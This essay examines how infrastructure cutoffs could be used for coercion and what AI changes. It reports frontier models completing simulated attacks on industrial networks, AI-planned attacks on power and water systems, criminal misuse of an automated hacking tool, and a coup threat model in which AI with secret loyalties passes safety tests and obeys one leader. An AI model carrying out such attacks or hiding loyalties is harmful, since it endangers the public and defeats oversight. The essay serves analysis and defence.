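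Sabotage is hardest to prevent where equipment stretches across open country. During the Palestinian revolt of 1936–39, the British broke a strike at Haifa by using navy engineers to run the trains and Jewish workers to run the port and refinery. They were much less successful at protecting the oil pipeline that ran from Iraq, which rebels blew up repeatedly. The British created a force of armed settlers to help guard it.

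Utilities already watch for intruders remotely. At a small American utility described in GUC's *Spotlight on Electric*, control-room staff respond to substation alarms by sending a crew to look. Sending a crew is enough to deal with a stray animal or a copper thief, but it would not stop a crowd, and the crew might not report a crowd they sympathised with.

Guards posted at the sites are ground forces, even if they never deal with protesters, and the number needed depends on how many sites must be held and for how long. If each site needs ten guards at a time, holding a control room and nine major substations for a few days takes 200 people working alternate 12-hour shifts. Holding 300 substations for months takes about five people for every post, to allow for rest and leave, or 15,000 in total. This total excludes the hundreds of thousands of small substations that supply streets and villages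 in a country the size of Britain.

Someone who only wanted to cut the power could leave most sites unguarded, since a saboteur who damages a dead substation makes the outage worse. Guards matter more when he wants to keep some users supplied or restore power later.

### A cutoff of days and a cutoff of months

A small group can do without most of the staff for a few days. Fourteen trained people on alternate 12-hour shifts could fill the seven seats in New York's control room, compared with 56 on the Swiss rota. Repairs and billing can wait. Power stations have some fuel in stock, and a coercer who wants only an outage doesn't need to run them.

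Power becomes harder to restore the longer a blackout lasts. When the grid is down, substations run their remote switches on batteries that last from a few hours to a few days. Once the batteries are flat, the control room can no longer close the switches, and somebody has to visit each site. A coercer might therefore start a blackout from one room and need hundreds of field workers to end it a week later. If they refuse, he can't restore power as he promised.

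Telecom shutdowns can last longer with fewer people because the network stays powered and its usual staff keep maintaining it. Iran didn't have to rebuild its network after its 88-day shutdown because thousands of employees kept going to work. They could tell themselves that they were maintaining the network for banks and hospitals, which was partly true.

Water systems need regular attention even when the supply is cut off. Treatment works use up chemicals that lorries have to deliver, pumps wear out, and water that stands in pipes for weeks can become unsafe. If the coercer keeps some districts supplied, someone has to test the water there.

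Equipment in any network breaks over months, and a boycott by foreign suppliers can do as much harm as a strike by workers. MERIP's *Iran's Oil Workers* (1980) reported that, a year after Iran's revolution, the oil industry was stripping some plants for parts to keep others running. The United States had stopped selling it spares, foreign technicians had left, and insurgents were sabotaging equipment. Crews in Ukraine have kept a grid running under fire, but they were working to supply their own country.

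Even if AI did every control-room job, people would still have to replace transformers, splice cables and refuel generators. Soldiers can force a technician to go to a broken pump, but they would have trouble telling whether he was working as fast as he could.

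## What AI changes

Coercing people with a cutoff requires getting control of a network, keeping it running for favoured users, deciding whom to disconnect, checking who has obeyed and sending crews to fix what breaks. Of these tasks, AI has advanced fastest at getting control by hacking, and it has barely changed the crews' work.

### Breaking into industrial systems

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first AI to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, also simulated the control technology used in power plants and factories. The Decoder reported that Mythos got stuck on the ordinary office network in that simulation and never reached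 the industrial equipment, so the test did not show whether it could have operated that equipment.

Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* describes a 13 May update in which Mythos reportedly became the first model to complete an industrial simulation called Cooling Tower, succeeding in about 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tried five times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, if nobody noticed the failed attempts and blocked access.

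By the autumn, AI models were moving real machinery in a laboratory. The American consultancy Booz Allen tested them in eight scenarios on isolated industrial equipment, and they met every objective. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that they needed just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised outer system to an industrial control network. That time seems to exclude getting past the outer defences.

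AI models differ a great deal at planning cyberattacks on power and water systems. The security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about potential targets and asked them for complete attack plans, 2,520 times in total. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered advanced succeeded in only 18–32%. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, succeeded in 36%. Its developer can't recall the copies or add safeguards to them. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes an earlier report that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use. A plan can still fail on a real network, and Frenos gains from alarming results because it sells protection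 against such attacks. But Frenos used a simple set-up, and a better one might have raised the scores.

The institute's hardest test, called Zero Energy, imitates a well-defended company and not a power station. It took five months to build, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, and the builders planted no deliberate weakness. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three models from OpenAI, another American developer:

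| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

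Still, $168 is very little compared with the roughly $183 million cost of the missiles and drones that Russia fired at Ukraine on 3 November 2026, which would pay for more than a million such runs. But a million intrusions wouldn't necessarily keep a city dark for a week. In the known attacks on Ukraine's grid, engineers restored power within hours, mostly by working the equipment by hand, and they can do this just as well if the hacker is an AI.

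Attackers could use AI to hit many utilities at once. Suppose hackers open the breakers at 300 substations, and the utility has 60 crews that each need 90 minutes per site, including the drive. Each crew would visit five sites, so restoring all the power would take seven and a half hours. If neighbouring utilities lent another 60 crews, no crew would visit more than three sites, and the work would take four and a half hours. But the neighbours won't lend any crews if they have the same problem that night, so simultaneous attacks might lengthen the blackout by three hours.

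A blackout lasting weeks would probably require broken equipment, which hackers might be able to cause. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only remote commands. Nobody has publicly shown that an AI model could do such damage across a grid, and the published tests don't measure whether one could.

### What attackers were doing by December 2026

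On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. Skinner (2026) adds in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had already responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organisations.

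The FBI's warning centres on ARTEX, a free AI tool for testing network defences. Attackers began misusing it within weeks of its release in July. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents. These tools automate work ranging from scouting a network to stealing data, so the warning isn't evidence that AI has turned off anyone's power or water.

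The spread of ARTEX suggests that governments will find tools like it hard to withdraw. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A count of exposed ARTEX control pages up to 24 November found 8,427, and 90% of them had first appeared after 8 October, although security researchers run some of these pages.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. It thinks the tools work faster, search more thoroughly and cost less than human attackers, but exploit no new kinds of weakness. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also reports that the tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later versions may not be. The NCSC thinks ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

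In Zero Energy, by contrast, the models built some of their own tools and found ways in that the designers hadn't planned. This is probably because the institute was testing the most capable models with their safeguards off, while the NCSC was describing attackers who mostly combine free tools with cheap open models or resold access. If open models catch up, the NCSC will need to revise its reassurance.

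The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally. A thief who wants a company's data still has no reason to black out the city around it, because a blackout would bring in engineers and investigators.

### Extortion by small groups

Ransomware gangs already coerce infrastructure companies without ground forces. They scramble a company's files and demand money for the key. In May 2021 one gang hit Colonial Pipeline, which supplies nearly half the fuel on the American east coast. Colonial itself shut down the pipeline as a precaution, paid about $4.4 million and restarted it after five days. The gang's key worked so slowly that the company relied largely on its own backups.

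This was compellence by a few people at a distance, and it met the conditions that most cutoffs in earlier sections did not. B was low because the payment was small compared with the losses from a closed pipeline. The chief executive could decide alone, and the gang could confirm the payment from anywhere. Gangs also have some reason to keep their promises, since future victims won't pay a gang that never sends the decryption key.

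Even so, most victims now refuse to pay. Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs, reported that 23% of its cases ended in payment in the third quarter of 2025, down from 85% in early 2019. Better backups probably explain part of the fall, since a company that can restore its own files has less reason to pay.

*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. The headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* gives the timeframe as "within two years". AI could let a gang of the same size extort many more companies at once, but it would help much less with a political demand. If anonymous hackers told a minister to resign, the minister couldn't be sure who they were, whether they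 could restore the service or whether they would be back the next month with another demand.

### Networks that already run themselves

Rulers who own a network don't need to hack it, but they need to keep it running, and much of that work is automatic. On a power grid, protective equipment disconnects a faulty line in a fraction of a second. Software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to keep supply equal to demand. In the large American electricity markets, another program recalculates every five minutes how much each station should produce.

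Automatic equipment also cuts people off. On 9 August 2019 lightning struck a British power line, and a gas-fired power station and an offshore wind farm both lost output. The grid's frequency fell, and devices around the country disconnected about 1.1 million customers. Engineers reconnected them within 45 minutes. The devices followed settings that people had chosen years earlier, so nobody decided that day which customers to disconnect.

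Telecom networks automatically route traffic around broken links and adjust the transmission power of their masts. At many water companies, pumps start when a tank runs low and stop when it is full. A small treatment works may have no staff on site overnight, and if something fails, the system sends an alarm to whoever is on call.

Nearly all of this is conventional software that follows fixed rules. It can balance a grid, but it can't carry out an instruction such as "keep the barracks and the loyal suburbs supplied for three months". That takes people who can turn the instruction into a plan and revise it when a transformer fails. AI agents may be able to do much of this work, including drafting switching plans, sorting alarms, forecasting demand and telling crews where to go. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial in which AI would read and analyse outage reports, which is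 closer to clerical work than to running a control room. No large grid operator appears to have let an AI agent take over its switching.

People can still override automation where they have a separate means of controlling the equipment. Control-room staff can take over from the dispatch software. At a typical substation, a technician can turn a selector from "remote" to "local", which blocks commands from the control room. An AI running the control room would need somebody to drive to the substation to turn it back.

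Remote overrides are fragile because they depend on a working connection. On 8 July 2022 a faulty change to network settings at Rogers, a Canadian telecom company, cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Its engineers struggled to repair the fault because their own remote access and many of their phones depended on the network that had failed. A network that relies on AI agents in a distant data centre could have the same problem, because the agents can't help to end a cutoff that breaks the connection to the data centre.

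### Choosing whom to cut off

AI reduces the staff needed to guess which households are disobeying. Secret police have compiled files on people for generations, but they needed large staffs to read what they collected. AI could combine work rosters, phone locations, payments and private messages to score how likely each home is to contain someone on strike. Officials would then disconnect the homes above a chosen score. They could also use AI to send each household its own message saying what to do and when the power would return.

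AI can make it easier to guess which homes to disconnect, but the guesses may still be inaccurate. In the earlier example of a city with 10,000 strikers, 84% of the disconnected homes had nobody on strike. Reducing that figure to 5% would mean wrongly flagging only about one in 2,000 homes without a striker, instead of one in 20. AI might achieve this when compliance with a demand leaves a clear record, such as hospital staff using electronic cards when they arrive at work. It would be much less reliable for vague offences such as sympathy for the opposition, because nobody has a reliable list of sympathisers for checking the guesses.

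Its mistakes would also cluster. A human official may mistake one nurse on maternity leave for a striker, but a model that makes the same error may disconnect every nurse on leave in the city. For those nurses, s would be about as high as r, so whole groups could conclude that obeying doesn't protect them, even if the overall error rate is low.

Australia had a milder version of this problem with its "Robodebt" scheme. From 2015 to 2019 officials used tax records to look for people who had received too much welfare. The system spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so it often invented debts for people who had worked for only part of it, then left them to disprove the debts. The government wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people before conceding that the method was unlawful. The scheme used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning, and went wrong on such a scale because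 the government had removed most of the human checking.

People would also change their behaviour. Strikers could leave their phones at work, lend each other staff cards or stop writing about the strike. A cutoff further reduces what the authorities can monitor, because a household without power or internet produces less data. Gohdes's research on Syria suggests that security services lose much of their ability to monitor people when they take them offline.

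Accurate detection doesn't guarantee obedience. United Nations investigators reported in March 2025 that Iran was using cameras, facial recognition and a phone app called Nazer to enforce its headscarf law. Approved users could report a car's number plate through the app, and the owner then received a warning that police might impound the car. By the end of that year, many women in Tehran were going out with their hair uncovered anyway. They understood the demand and how to comply, but so many disobeyed that the police could punish only a fraction of them, and the government had hesitated to enforce a harsher law that parliament had passed. If the government could cut off services remotely, it could punish far more of them, but it would still fear another uprising.

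### Replacing the people who might refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that if advanced AI could do the jobs of soldiers, civil servants and workers, a leader would no longer need their support. Today even a dictator depends on these people, who can refuse to cooperate. Strikes and civil disobedience might have no effect if the ruler could replace the people taking part with AI.

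Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, able to surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and administration, along with robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. They describe three ways these systems would raise the risk of a coup. First, institutions could replace their staff with AI that is openly loyal to the leader. Second, someone could build AI with secret loyalties, which might pass safety tests and later act against its users. For example, the head of an AI company might order its AI workers to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to the systems that armies buy. Third, a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

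Cutoffs play little part in the main scenarios of Forethought's report. In these scenarios, military robots obey one person, hackers seize an army's autonomous weapons, a company secretly builds its own, or a politician uses AI advice to carry out a conventional takeover. Forethought notes that successful coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions, as long as other forces did not intervene. Its argument about staff still applies directly to utilities, because utility workers' refusals helped defeat the Kapp putsch in 1920 and bring down Northern Ireland's executive in 1974.

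With fewer staff, there would be less chance of someone refusing to take part in a long blackout. Filling the seven control-room seats in New York day and night takes about 56 people. If AI left a single human supervisor on each shift, eight would be enough. If each person had a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that nobody refused would be about 6% with 56 people (0.95^56) and 66% with eight.

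Real staff watch one another, so refusals tend to come together or not at all, and a government can replace or threaten the first person to object. But the calculation also leaves out that a coercer can more easily choose eight people for their loyalty than 56, and that a smaller staff has fewer people who might warn a journalist.

Forethought doesn't assume that the AI would obey by default. It expects strong pressure to make AI in government and the military follow the law, but it also expects leaders to push for obedience to themselves, and developers to struggle to specify what a system should do when a leader's orders conflict with the law. An AI that put the law first could be a better safeguard than human staff in one way, because every copy might refuse an illegal order at the same moment, and none would have a family to threaten.

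An AI that follows the law may be a weak safeguard against cutoffs. India's home secretaries can legally shut down the internet, and Myanmar's generals used a law that the elected government had used before them. An AI trained to obey lawful orders would probably have carried out most of those shutdowns. Some of the human staff who objected to such orders did so because they thought the orders were wrong, regardless of whether they were legal.

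AI could weaken a strike without replacing every worker. If AI had been able to guide a few army engineers in running Ballylumford power station in 1974, the strikers would have lost some of their leverage. They could still have shut down or damaged the plant before leaving, and crews would still have had to deliver fuel and fix pumps. AI threatens the leverage of control-room workers and planners sooner than that of the people who handle the machinery.

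### Disruption at the right moment

In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to Mythos only to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix weaknesses before other developers caught up. By May this had prompted a narrower argument about coups than Forethought's. The argument is that a small group doesn't need overwhelming force if it can disrupt a critical system at the right moment, and that a model like Mythos reduces the number of skilled people it would have to recruit. On this view, the possibility that a few hackers could cut off a ministry's or loyal garrison's communications on the night of a coup is a greater danger than the possibility that AI could run a country.

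The argument seems right about recruitment. Each extra person in a plot might talk, and a plotter who once needed a team of experienced hackers might now need one competent person and a capable model. It is less clear how often a lack of hacking skill has held plotters back. One reply to the argument was that motivated young hackers can already get into important systems with ordinary tools, and that the break-in rarely decides the outcome. The history of coups supports the second point. The Soviet plotters of 1991 controlled Gorbachev's phone lines from the start, and Yoon's soldiers were inside South Korea's parliament building. Both attempts failed because others resisted and too few soldiers would use force.

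According to another reply, the real problem was secrecy. While only one company has such a model, anyone who wants to gain or keep power has a reason to pressure, infiltrate or seize that company. Releasing the model widely would make it less useful to them, because defenders could use it to find and fix the same weaknesses. Glasswing's supporters could answer that fixes take time, so an early release would have helped attackers before it helped defenders.

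By November, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder cyber range than the one Mythos completed in April. This settled part of the dispute by showing that no single company had a unique hacking tool. The remaining gap is between the leading companies, which can run their models without safeguards, and everyone else.

Countries with few networks, weak institutions and an army that doesn't reliably obey civilians are probably much more exposed than others. A two-hour loss of communications might confuse a divided army long enough to matter, whereas a united army might just follow its standing orders.

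### Could this happen before capable robots exist?

If a cutoff could control a population by itself, someone with enough AI might seize power without waiting for robots that can fight, patrol and repair. Whether that is plausible depends on what the cutoff is meant to achieve.

| Aim | What AI could take over without robots | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Outage lasting hours | Most of the hacking, or the operator's switching | Choose the target, or give the order |
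| Incapacitation for days or weeks | Updating filters and spotting ways round them | Search for satellite terminals, disperse crowds that form anyway |
| Compellence with a small demand | Choosing targets, delivering the demand, confirming payment | Repair anything that breaks |
| Compellence with a large demand | Surveillance and planning | Check compliance, guard sites, restore service |
| Lasting rule | Much of the office work of government | Police, guard, repair, grow food and deliver it |

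Causing an outage doesn't require robots. In tests, AI can already do much of the hacking, and an operator's own staff have always been able to black out a city from one room. Preventing people from organising also takes mostly software for the first few days, until they find other ways to communicate. AI might extend that period by blocking new VPNs faster than people can set them up. But people are still needed to find and remove a satellite dish on a roof in Tehran, or to clear a square that has already filled. Egypt's government shut down communications in January 2011 and still failed to clear the square.

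Small demands for money don't need robots either, as in the Colonial Pipeline ransom. Demands for territory, a change of government or a return to work are harder to win without them, and better planning or hacking would seldom have removed the obstacles in the earlier cases. Cuban leaders doubted that concessions would end the pressure, and many Ukrainians have the same doubt about Russia. AI can't give a coercer a record of keeping his word, though it might help him write clearer terms.

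Lasting rule depends most on physical work. People have to repair water mains and transformers and deliver food by lorry, and the ruler needs them to keep doing this while he threatens to withhold the water, power and food. Northern Ireland's electricity company had more than 1,400 people working at the height of the repairs after Storm Éowyn, and AI in the control room wouldn't have replaced most of them. If the ruler cuts off the region where the repair crews live, the repairs may stop. He also has to be able to arrest people who ignore the cutoff.

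A better argument for the claim is that rulers have managed without robots by hiring people. Crews may keep a network running for wages without supporting the ruler, as Iran's telecom workers did through an 88-day shutdown, and police may do the same. AI would let a ruler manage without the officials, analysts and operators who are best placed to stop an order within hours. He would still need field workers, but their refusal takes days or weeks to have an effect. This would make it easier for someone who already commands the police and army to tighten his hold, well before robots could replace either.

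An outsider has no such advantage. A company executive or a group of hackers with excellent AI might cause brief chaos, but they would then need soldiers to obey them rather than arrest them. Drones could reduce the need for soldiers sooner than humanoid robots could. They can already watch a fence or attack whoever approaches it, so guarding a substation may become automatic long before repairing one does. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but it also says that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

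### Defending against hackers

The defender can use the same AI. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses: strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating intrusions, and responding automatically. The British government has tried the first on its own networks in Project DROMOS. It planned the project as a four-week pilot, then expanded it into live systems, where AI found hundreds of potential weaknesses, some of them critical. The government has also set aside £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses across the country's infrastructure and economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents.

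The NCSC believes defenders will keep a structural advantage because they own the network, can change it and can decide what counts as normal behaviour on it. But David Chismon, one of its senior technologists, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. Both could be right, because owners benefit from their advantage only if they use it, and they still have to fix a weakness after it is found.

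Security flaws take especially long to fix in industrial systems. An office can restart its computers at night, but a water company that tests an update on a working plant risks stopping the water, and many operators are short of staff and money. Unexpected network traffic can disrupt industrial equipment, so even a failed attack or a clumsy security scan may interrupt service. Basic measures still matter most. After the Mythos tests, the AI Security Institute recommended regular updates, strict access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

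*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI now recommends automatic containment of AI attacks, along with human approval of payments. Containment means isolating a suspect computer before the intruder can move on, which human staff may be too slow to do. But if a defensive AI isolates the computers that run a hundred substations on a power grid, the control room loses control of them just as it would in a successful attack, so a hacker might only have to cause enough false alarms. Futurescot reports that the Cyber Shield plan requires AI that owners can trust to make safe changes in real time, and that some of the capabilities the plan requires still need research. Under the plan, each organisation keeps control of its own AI agents.

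When prevention fails, somebody has to run the equipment by hand. In Locked Shields, an annual exercise in Tallinn, teams from many countries defend simulated infrastructure under attack. Tim Conway, an instructor at the SANS Institute, an American security training organisation, says the main thing is "how you operate critical infrastructure through a successful attack". But nearly all the participants are military, and few are the power engineers who would have to keep the equipment running. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* recommends closer coordination between the federal government, the military, companies and local authorities to handle an attack on several sectors at once.

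Automation can weaken the protection that human operators provide against deliberate cutoffs. A utility that lets AI run its control room will be tempted to employ fewer operators, and those who remain will get less practice. Fewer operators also means fewer people who might refuse an abusive order. Keeping enough trained staff to run the network manually for a week would protect against hackers and, to some extent, against abuse by the people who control the utility.

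### Defending against whoever gives the orders

Patching and backups can't stop a government from shutting off a system it legally controls. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one company's hidden loyalty or one leader's influence over it can't affect all of them. The suppliers would have to be independent in practice, because two companies that build on the same model may share its flaws, and both may have to obey the same order.

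A utility could use AI systems from several suppliers and follow a rule that Anderson and Fuloria borrowed from nuclear weapons, that a dangerous action should be hard to start and easy to reverse. For example, two AI systems from different companies and a human operator might all have to approve disconnecting more than 10,000 homes, while any one of them could reconnect them. If each had a 5% chance of approving a wrongful cutoff, and their errors were independent, all three would approve one about once in 8,000 cases. Pressure from a president would make their errors correlated, so the real protection would be weaker.

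Laws could also limit who may order a cutoff. Existing laws in democracies grant broad powers. A US law from 1934 lets the president close or take over communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, and a British law from 2003 lets ministers have a provider's service suspended to protect public safety or national security. India's rules require a review, but no judge takes part in it and officials can renew shutdowns repeatedly. A stronger rule would require a judge's approval within a day or two, make the order lapse unless the judge renewed it, and forbid cutting off electricity or water to punish conduct unrelated to the supply. It should also require a named official to justify each disconnection, even when the decision has been handed to an AI.

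Such rules restrain governments that expect courts to enforce them. In Iran in 2026, a court's order did not determine whether the internet came back, so some protection has to be built into the equipment. A meter that holds a few days' reserve of electricity gives a family time to appeal. The later Dutch meters offer more protection. They have no remote switch, so anyone who wants to cut off just one of those homes has to send somebody to do it.
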